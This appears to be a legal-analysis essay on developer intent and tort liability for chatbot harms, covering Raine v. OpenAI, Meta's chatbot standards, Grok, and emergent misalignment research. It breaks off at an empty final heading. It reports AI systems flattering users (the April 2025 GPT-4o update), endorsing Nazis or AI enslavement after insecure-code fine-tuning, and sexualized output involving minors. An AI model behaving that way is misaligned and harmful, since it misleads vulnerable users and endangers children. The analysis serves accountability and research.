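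The amended complaint has seven counts: strict product liability for the design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets a family recover what the dead person could have claimed. None is an intentional tort, but the unfair-competition count relies on a criminal statute against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide. To show a violation, the Raines rely on what GPT-4o told Adam, but they would still have to show that a person at OpenAI acted deliberately. Even if they succeeded, the unfair-competition law allows private plaintiffs an injunction or restitution, but not damages for a death.

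An intentional tort would be hard to prove. The most likely one, intentional infliction of emotional distress, normally requires conduct aimed at a particular person. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about toxic waste that reached neighbors' wells, California's Supreme Court treated the company's knowledge of those particular neighbors as essential. OpenAI's staff presumably did not know of Adam Raine when they wrote the Model Spec.

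The new theory matters mainly for punitive damages, which section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows for "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice means either intent to injure or despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The Raines plead conscious disregard, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. They have to seek punitive damages through the survival action, because California generally doesn't allow them for wrongful death.

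For a corporation to owe punitive damages, section 3294 also requires proof that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the misconduct. California courts define managing agents as people with real authority over company policy. This requirement is harder to meet when a junior employee makes a bad decision alone than when the decision is in a published company policy that the chief executive has publicly defended, as Altman has defended the Spec.

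The Raines also do not have to show that any of these people knew about Adam, because the statute refers to the safety of "others". Statistical knowledge, which is not enough for intent, can therefore support punitive damages. The Raines cite an interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He multiplied about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide by the roughly 10 percent of people who use ChatGPT. His estimate counts users who die by suicide, whether or not ChatGPT caused their deaths, and he gave it five months after Adam's death. But the calculation is easy, and OpenAI could have done it earlier.

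But the Spec also gives OpenAI a defense to punitive damages. A company that bans its model from encouraging self-harm, and tells it to direct people in danger to immediate help, doesn't look indifferent to their safety. To overcome that defense, the Raines need evidence that senior people knew the ban was failing and kept GPT-4o in use anyway. They allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned tests into a week to launch before Google. They also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags would show that OpenAI had a record of the danger to one identifiable boy, but they wouldn't by themselves show that any employee, let alone a senior one, had read it.

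### Chatbots as products

The Raines' two strict-liability counts depend on ChatGPT being a product. The most important ruling on that question so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 following long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of the case to proceed but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

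Conway's distinction makes the Model Spec more useful to plaintiffs. If a family objects only to particular sentences, the company can reply that the lawsuit is about expression. A rule that tells the model to continue every conversation about suicide is easier to describe as part of the app's design. A complaint that the model was too sympathetic is harder to classify, since sympathy is both a design choice and a way of speaking. The parties in Conway's case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and it does not bind the California court hearing *Raine*.

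### The case in late 2026

By late 2026, there was no reported ruling on what the Model Spec proves. On February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI, a move that OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). He paused all 12 cases, including any challenge to the legal basis of the claims, until a coordinating judge took over. A federal case against OpenAI, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding separately. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, but that decision concerned its overlap with the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

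The later plaintiffs in California have adopted much of the Raines' description of ChatGPT. When seven of them asked the court to join the cases, their lawyers listed its persistent memory, humanlike manner, flattery, constant availability and "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement". The Raines made the last accusation too when they attacked the rule against quitting, but a plaintiff could try to prove it from the model's behavior without relying on the Spec. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represented the Raines when they first sued, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

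OpenAI revised the Spec again five days after the Raines amended their complaint, but courts limit the use of later changes as proof of earlier fault. Plaintiffs who sue over newer models may find it easier to connect the Spec to a model's replies, because OpenAI has said publicly since February 2025 that it trains its models to follow the Spec. In May 2024, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not yet used the Spec in its then-current form.

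## Written permissions at Meta and xAI

OpenAI could point to a rule against the worst messages in the Raines' complaint. Meta was in a harder position in August 2025, when Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that permitted chatbots to do things most people would consider wrong in themselves. The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which replies to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products.

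### What Meta's standards allowed

*Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters article carried by Global News, reports that Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could also praise a child's looks, and one example involved an eight-year-old. It could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also let a chatbot argue, on request, that one race is less intelligent than another.

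Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta did not release the revised version.

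These passages give one example of an acceptable compliment, another of an unacceptable one, and an age threshold, so they look more like a deliberate attempt to draw a line than a mistake that slipped into a 200-page document. The drafts would help to settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley demanded all of them in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), along with the names of those who had approved the policies. Senator Markey noted in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* that Meta purports to keep children off its platforms. If it does, it did not need a rule about flattering an eight-year-old, and the rule suggests that someone there expected to need it.

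### A permission compared with a command

The fasting instruction was a command, and whoever wrote it wanted the chatbot to leave out the doctor. A permission is weaker evidence of what its writer wanted. Whoever wrote Meta's rule may have disliked romantic conversations with children, and the standards included a caution that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A prosecutor who had to prove purpose could make little use of the standards.

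A permission is much better evidence of awareness, since nobody can permit a kind of conversation without having thought of it. It therefore helps to prove recklessness, because awareness of the risk is usually the hardest element to establish. It fits the lower German threshold for intent even better, because its author foresaw that kind of conversation and accepted it.

The plaintiff still has to connect the reply to a harm. That is easier here than in the fasting example, because many people would say a company wrongs a child by having its software flirt with them, whether or not the child later falls ill. American criminal statutes against soliciting minors, however, generally require a person with a sexual purpose, and a permissive rule doesn't show that anyone at Meta had one.

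Permitting a behavior also affects a model differently from banning it. Suppose a contractor grades 1,000 draft replies, and 20 of them flirt with a user who has said she is 14. Under a ban, the contractor marks down all 20, and training makes such replies rarer. Under the permission, all 20 pass, so training doesn't remove the behavior, which the model probably learned from romantic fiction on the web. Although Meta would not have written the flirting, it would have told the people who could remove it to leave it alone. In a negligence suit, that would be a failure to take a precaution that required very little effort. Meta deleted the lines granting the permission within weeks of a reporter's questions.

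Meta's chatbots sometimes went beyond what the company's written rules allowed. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in graphic sexual roleplay with users of any age. Meta can say these replies broke its rules, much as OpenAI can say of ChatGPT's. A plaintiff could answer that a model trained to accept romance with children will not reliably stay within the company's limits.

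*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes grading each contributor to an AI system by how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Meta's rule ranks high on that scale because it specifies both the conduct and the child's age. Hilbert also argues that an AI system's output can always be traced to human intentions, because somebody chose the objective, the data and the setting. That is true, but a deliberate choice doesn't by itself show that the developer had the harm in mind. The second chatbot company in the fasting example chose its reward deliberately but never thought about doctors.

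### What sign-off adds

Meta recorded its approvals in the standards, so it can't easily blame a contractor acting without approval. In the Volkswagen case, prosecutors had to reconstruct approvals from emails and engineers' accounts of meetings. A California plaintiff who must tie the misconduct to senior people to get punitive damages can start with those who signed off on the standards.

Approving a 200-page document doesn't prove that an executive read a particular passage in it. An executive who did read the passage knew what it allowed. Signing without reading it was careless, which is much less serious than malice, unless the executive deliberately avoided reading it so as not to know what it allowed.

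Approval by lawyers can help either side. A company can use it to show that it took the legal risks seriously, and honest reliance on a lawyer's advice can defeat a charge of willful lawbreaking. But to use that defense, the company generally has to give up the confidentiality of the advice, which lets its opponents read any warnings the lawyers gave.

Objections are usually better evidence than signatures, as they were at Volkswagen. In January 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta, made public a set of the company's internal messages. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote two years earlier that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic characters under 18. Meta's global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should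 push to block this. In March 2024 an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

The cited messages are employees' accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg wanted, and none came from him. Some are favorable to him. According to one, he thought Meta should block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone relied on this when he accused the state of cherry-picking. Jurors could believe all of the messages, because a chief executive can ban explicit conversations and still let teenagers have romantic ones. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions that same month.

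### *New Mexico v. Meta*

New Mexico sued in December 2023, before Meta had released the chatbots, and most of the case concerned Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. MLex reports that jurors counted 37,500 unfair or deceptive practices and reached a similar finding on unconscionable ones, each carrying the maximum penalty of $5,000:

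(37,500 + 37,500) × $5,000 = $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a public nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6, he found for the state and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

Statistical knowledge of harm is far more useful in a nuisance case than in one about intent. New Mexico's nuisance statute covers anyone who "knowingly" maintains something injurious to public health. The victim is the community, so the state did not have to name a child whom Meta knew it would hurt. One of the state's experts estimated that 21 percent of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. Nobody can identify those children, and the figure covers every company's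 platforms, both of which would be serious obstacles in a battery suit. Biedscheid held that the harm was a "highly probable" result of Meta's design, but reduced the payment because other companies shared responsibility.

The judgment devoted only four paragraphs to the chatbots. Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using them as instructed. Biedscheid was unimpressed, because the company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its age checks. He found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that people would misuse chatbots in harmful ways. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a minor.

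That order forbids what the Content Risk Standards had permitted, but Biedscheid did not mention the standards and did not need them to find misuse foreseeable. The standards would matter more to a plaintiff trying to prove conscious disregard.

The same month, Meta settled with 29 other states for $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Top Takeaways From Meta's $17B Kid Safety Deal*. A separate agreement in Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

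### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers users in public on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI wrote that it intended Grok to be "helpful and truthful". It blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and changed code outside the language model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought back retired instructions.

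xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI identified as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep its replies engaging.

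None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They prove that someone at xAI had once wanted a blunt chatbot that matched the posts it replied to, but not that anyone wanted this result. The result was still foreseeable, because X has plenty of extremist posts for a chatbot to match, and in 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay within a day of launching it, after users got it to post similar material.

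The ablations connect particular wording to particular behavior, which is the kind of evidence the Raines lack. An engineer can test a line in a system prompt by deleting it and running the same model again, whereas testing a rule used in training may mean training another model. However, xAI chose which lines to test. Shortly before the incident, it had added a line to Grok's public prompt about not shying away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted that line as the posts spread but did not include it among the three lines.

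If xAI's account is right, Grok departed from its maker's plan, which resembles a manufacturing defect. But a plaintiff also needs an injury that the law recognizes, and in the United States hateful remarks about a group rarely give any individual a claim. In France, however, denying the Holocaust is a crime, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's posts about Auschwitz to an existing investigation of X.

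### Grok's "spicy" mode

Around the beginning of 2026, users of X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people, some of them minors, into sexualized images, and it often complied in public. Since August 2025, xAI had offered a "spicy" mode in its image and video generator that allowed nudity. In its published safety instructions, xAI also told Grok to assume good intent and not to treat certain words for young people as necessarily implying a minor. It is less clear how far those instructions governed the image generator.

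The nudity mode shows that xAI meant to produce sexual images. Many of them were wrongful because the people in them had not consented or were children, but the mode does not prove that xAI wanted such images. An instruction to assume good intent comes closer to proving it, because it tells the model how to handle doubtful requests. If one in 200 doubtful requests concerns a minor, a model that grants them all will make 500 abuse images for every 100,000 doubtful requests. Its developer could be nearly certain that some requests would produce abuse images, without knowing which ones.

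What xAI learned while Grok was running may matter more than the original wording. The images appeared in public replies, and Musk "played into and promoted" the trend at one point, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). In January xAI limited the tool on X to paying subscribers, and some days later it announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. xAI can hardly claim that it did not know what Grok was doing when the images between those two steps were made.

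Barmann (2026) reports in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon have sued X and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to ABC 10 News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), the states' central allegation is that the companies designed Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity. A proposed class action in California goes further, alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok make child sex abuse images and then trains the model on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs can prove that xAI trained Grok on these images, the company could not blame users for the training.

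xAI otherwise blames users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make abuse images. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls it the first case of its kind and notes that xAI is defending suits based on the opposite theory, that the developer is responsible. Both theories can be true, since a user can be guilty of a crime that the developer should have foreseen and prevented.

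Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them. It can find a violation without proving that anyone intended harm.

Prosecutors in Paris widened their criminal inquiry in January to cover the sexualized images. On February 3 they searched X's offices and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offenses include complicity in possessing and distributing abuse images. Under French law, an accomplice must have helped knowingly, so prosecutors would also need to show what particular people at X knew, and when. X has denied wrongdoing.

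### Malice without a written permission

Jurors in Los Angeles have already found malice in a case where no rule permitted the harm. The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* reports that she showed jurors internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had acted with malice, oppression and fraud.

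The National Law Review's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube* gives the division of responsibility and of the damages:

| | Share of responsibility | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 70 percent | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| YouTube | 30 percent | $900,000 | $900,000 |

As in *Raine*, conscious disregard of safety was enough for malice, so jurors did not have to find that anyone at Meta wanted to hurt K.G.M. They inferred the companies' state of mind from what executives knew and which features they kept. The jurors were not unanimous, but California requires only nine of 12 to agree in a civil case.

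On June 9 Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, finding ample evidence for it and for the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, as Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*. The appeals matter far more than the $6 million because thousands of similar suits are pending.

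### The bind in the companies' defenses

The appeals will probably depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Kuhl held that it does not cover a company's own design choices. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) notes that the jury was repeatedly instructed not to consider content.

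According to Hollingsworth LLP's summary, Meta replies that the plaintiff's addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photographs. That is a serious argument, since a feed without content would not addict anyone. Biedscheid accepted part of it when he chose his remedies. He refused to restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, partly because they determine how users see other people's posts. But he limited push notifications and hid "like" counts from teenagers by default.

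The argument hardly works for a chatbot, because no other person wrote the reply. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, made this point about Meta's standards when she distinguished allowing a user to post troubling material from producing it. A developer can respond that the reply is its own speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards.

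Within two months, a federal appeals court used that reasoning against the companies. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of a ten-year-old girl sued because TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking challenge to her daughter, who died attempting it. The judges held that if a recommendation is TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect it, because it isn't information that someone else provided. Other appeals courts disagree, and Hilbert notes that the Supreme Court has not yet resolved the split.

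The companies have a good argument that Section 230 protects their recommendations, because it protects publishers and choosing what to include is part of publishing. The editor of an anthology expresses something by choosing the poems, even though other people wrote them. But a chatbot's reply isn't selected from other people's writing. Besides the company, only the user could be considered its author, and the user may have typed ten words.

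Written standards worsen the bind for a developer that claims its chatbot's replies are its own speech. The majority in *Moody* relied on the platforms' content standards and left open whether a feed that merely responds to users' behavior is expression. The developer would therefore want to show that people had decided what the chatbot may say. Meta's Content Risk Standards would be excellent evidence of that, but they would hurt Meta on almost every other issue. Hilbert describes a related argument, by Austin and Levy, that output counts as speech only if the speaker knows what is being said. A developer that meets this test has nearly conceded that it foresaw the reply. If it argues that nobody could have predicted the reply, it weakens its claim that the reply was its speech.

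Developers can avoid some of this by relying on users' right to receive information, whoever produced it. The judge in *Garcia* left the status of chatbot output open. But the First Amendment does not protect abuse images of real children, and it gives states more room to keep sexual material from minors than from adults, so this argument may help least with the conduct at issue here. Biedscheid weighed the First Amendment and Section 230 before leaving Meta's recommendations unchanged, but he mentioned neither when he banned romantic chatbot conversations with minors.

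## GPT-4o's flattery and the insecure-code experiments

Meta's standards described the conduct that people later objected to. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and encouraged bad ideas, although nobody had asked for that and the Model Spec prohibited it. The behavior came from a change in how OpenAI scored the model's answers. The second company in the fasting example made much the same mistake when it trained its chatbot on users' ratings.

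### The April 2025 update

In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's answers on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and made changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

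OpenAI has not published its weights, but invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a foolish business plan, and the model can answer in two ways.

| | Primary signal | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If users' ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4w. The scores are equal at w = 0.375, so an engineer could switch training from favoring candor to favoring flattery by raising w from 0.3 to 0.4, without writing anything about flattery.

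The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it was partly testing for the same approval it had just rewarded in training. Some in-house experts said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the company had not asked these experts to look for it, and none of its launch tests measured it. OpenAI launched the model because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

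The update reached everyone by Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Suppose a user told GPT-4o on the Saturday that they had stopped taking medication for psychosis, GPT-4o praised the decision, and the user was later hospitalized. The user could not show intent, because OpenAI did not want the model to answer that way and did not know about the user. (Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so his parents' complaint about flattery relates to earlier versions.)

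Negligence is much more plausible. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, so a developer that rewards approval should expect some flattery. Testing for it would have cost little for a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Recklessness would be harder to prove, because "slightly off" hardly warns of danger and OpenAI reversed the update within days. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if OpenAI had kept the update for another month because people enjoyed it.

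### The specification as the intended design

The hospitalized user might also argue that GPT-4o had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departed from its intended design. Liability for these defects is strict, so the user wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A soda company, for example, is liable when a bottle explodes even if it inspects every one. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that since 1998 the Restatement has instead judged design defects by weighing risks against benefits, which is closer to negligence.

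OpenAI says the Model Spec outlines its models' "intended behavior". The April 11, 2025 version includes the rule "Don't be sycophantic", under which the model should be a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI has said that the effects of the GPT-4o update were unintended. If the Spec is the intended design, the user received a product that departed from it, and OpenAI's good test results are no defense.

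Meta would fare better under the same reasoning. If its chatbot flirted with a child in a way the Content Risk Standards allowed, the chatbot would be working as designed, so the family would have to show that the design itself was bad. If a developer had no written rules, a plaintiff would have very little basis for showing that the system departed from its design. Strict liability would therefore fall hardest on the developers that wrote the most careful prohibitions.

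Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, calls this a "perfection tax" in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026). He contrasts AI safety rules with an airbag, which its maker intends to deploy when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows those triggers and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers write AI safety rules as outcomes, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended. Geistfeld would ask instead whether the system was more dangerous than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product without risk.

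That test would remove the tax, but it fits flattery poorly. The people who tried the update liked it, and no one would learn from a general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes that it had begun to agree with them too readily.

OpenAI's lawyers could reply more simply, here and in *Raine*, that every copy had the same fault. That wouldn't settle the matter, because California's *Barker* decision covers products that differ from the maker's intended result as well as products that differ from other units of the same line. If a factory uses the wrong steel for a year, for example, every car it builds that year differs from what the maker intended.

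The plan itself is harder to identify. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), a suit over the crash of an F-16 fighter, a federal appeals court distinguished a manufacturing defect, which is a configuration nobody intended, from an intended configuration that has unwanted results. An engineer who wants a ladder to hold 300 pounds but draws one that holds 200 has made a design error, even though every ladder falls short of the goal.

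Like the ladder, OpenAI's update seems to match its design, because the company trained the model with data and rewards it had chosen. A plaintiff could answer that nobody chose the billions of numbers inside the model, but that is true of every trained model, so on that view none could match its design.

Some training failures would qualify as manufacturing defects. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a training run in which a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. They had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce it constantly. If OpenAI had released that model, every copy would have had a manufacturing defect, because the training run departed from the plan.

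The Spec also lacks the tolerances found in engineering drawings. A drawing might specify 10 millimeters plus or minus 0.05, and a part outside that range is faulty. OpenAI described its aims without setting an acceptable failure rate, and warned in the same document that its models did not yet fully meet those aims. If 500 million people each send ten messages a week and the model breaks a rule in one reply out of 1,000, five million replies a week are defective under a literal reading of the Spec. A plaintiff can fairly answer that a bottler owes damages for the one bad bottle in a million, whatever its average. But nobody can yet describe a sound conversation as exactly as a bottler can describe a sound bottle.

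Launch tests could supply the missing limit on how much flattery is acceptable. Suppose a developer decides to release a model only if it flatters users in fewer than 2 percent of test conversations. If it mistakenly ships one that does so in 10 percent, it has departed from its own limit. OpenAI had no such limit for sycophancy in April 2025. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioral problems block a launch, so a later plaintiff may have better evidence than the wording of the Spec.

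Plaintiffs have mostly sued over design instead. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that they plead sycophancy as a design defect and a foreseeable result of training. That is also the better claim for the April update, because a plaintiff who needs a reasonable alternative design can point to the previous version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored in about 24 hours. An expert could test that version with the message about medication.

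### Training on insecure code

Researchers had written about flattery for years before the GPT-4o update. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, reported a side effect of training on insecure code that almost nobody had expected.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), researchers collected 6,000 examples of a programming request followed by code with a security flaw that the example didn't mention. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models, which means they trained the finished models a little further on this small, specialized set. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user tired of their husband should poison him. GPT-4o gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions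 and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. Without the extra training, it almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

Two controls narrowed down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on secure code written for the same requests showed no misalignment. A model trained on the same insecure code also showed none when the user in each example had asked for it for educational purposes. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference came from whether the user had an innocent reason for wanting it.

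In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they worded the questions like the educational requests in the training data, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. They also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code format.

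One of the insecure-code experiments used a system prompt that nearly repeats the retired instruction from the Grok incident about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Ordinary GPT-4.1 behaved normally under this prompt, but versions trained on insecure code, with a prompt in the training data describing the assistant as evil, gave misaligned answers at a high rate. If one company trains a model like that and another writes the system prompt, both may fail to foresee how the model will behave.

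Other researchers have found the effect less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They also note that the original team chose the questions behind the 20 percent figure after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice corrected a misaligned model, but much of the improvement disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that reported rates depend on who or what judges the answers and on where the researchers set the threshold, so an expert witness who cites the 20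 percent figure to a jury should expect to be questioned about it at length.

### When a danger becomes foreseeable

Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real results with invented ones. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

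Courts rarely get evidence about foreseeability as good as this survey. Jurors know what happened, and people who know an outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. The researchers in the survey did not know which results were real. They also knew more about AI safety than the reasonable developer a court would imagine, so if the results surprised them, that developer would have been surprised too.

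The survey's weakness is that it covered particular results, whereas a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a plaintiff could call that the same kind of harm. I expect many judges would disagree, because the known danger was that a model would stop refusing harmful requests. Betley's models still refused many of them, including one for a napalm recipe, and gave their worst answers to harmless questions. A developer who tested for the danger known in 2024 could easily have missed this problem.

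In *Roe v. Minister of Health* (1954), the English Court of Appeal rejected the claims of two men injured by a danger that science had not yet discovered. In 1947 they received spinal injections of anesthetic from glass ampoules that the hospital had stored in phenol, a disinfectant. Phenol had seeped in through invisible cracks, and it paralyzed both men. A textbook first warned of this in 1951. Lord Denning said that judges must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", but that a hospital doing the same thing after the warning would be negligent.

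Suppose a software company fine-tunes a support chatbot on its own old code, much of it insecure, and a bored customer follows the chatbot's dangerous suggestion for passing the time. A court could reasonably expect different precautions at each date in the table, even though the company's choice is the same.

| Date of training | What researchers had published | What the company should check |
|---|---|---|
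| January 2025 | Fine-tuning can weaken refusals | Whether the chatbot still refuses harmful requests |
| January 2026 | Insecure code or bad medical advice can make a model volunteer harmful answers | Its answers to harmless questions on other subjects |
| December 2026 | The problem can stay hidden until a prompt resembles the training data | Its answers when those questions look like coding requests |

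The company would probably pass the 2025 check and have a good defense. By late 2026 it would also know of an easy precaution. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learn the assigned task before they become misaligned. In 71 percent of the cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of task performance. In Hand's formula, publication raises the probability of harm (P) that a reasonable developer would estimate, and a remedy like this lowers the burden of precaution (B).

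Neither change happens on the day a paper comes out, because Choi argues that courts won't expect developers to have adopted last month's research. But in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert and required them to keep up with scientific discoveries. A company that trained its chatbot in January 2025 and still runs it also has to respond to what researchers have learned since.

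Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the prospect of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A developer that discovers a danger makes it foreseeable to itself, and publishing the finding makes it foreseeable to competitors too. The duty to keep up with published science only partly corrects this disincentive, because it gives nobody a reason to publish first.

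### What a developer should expect now

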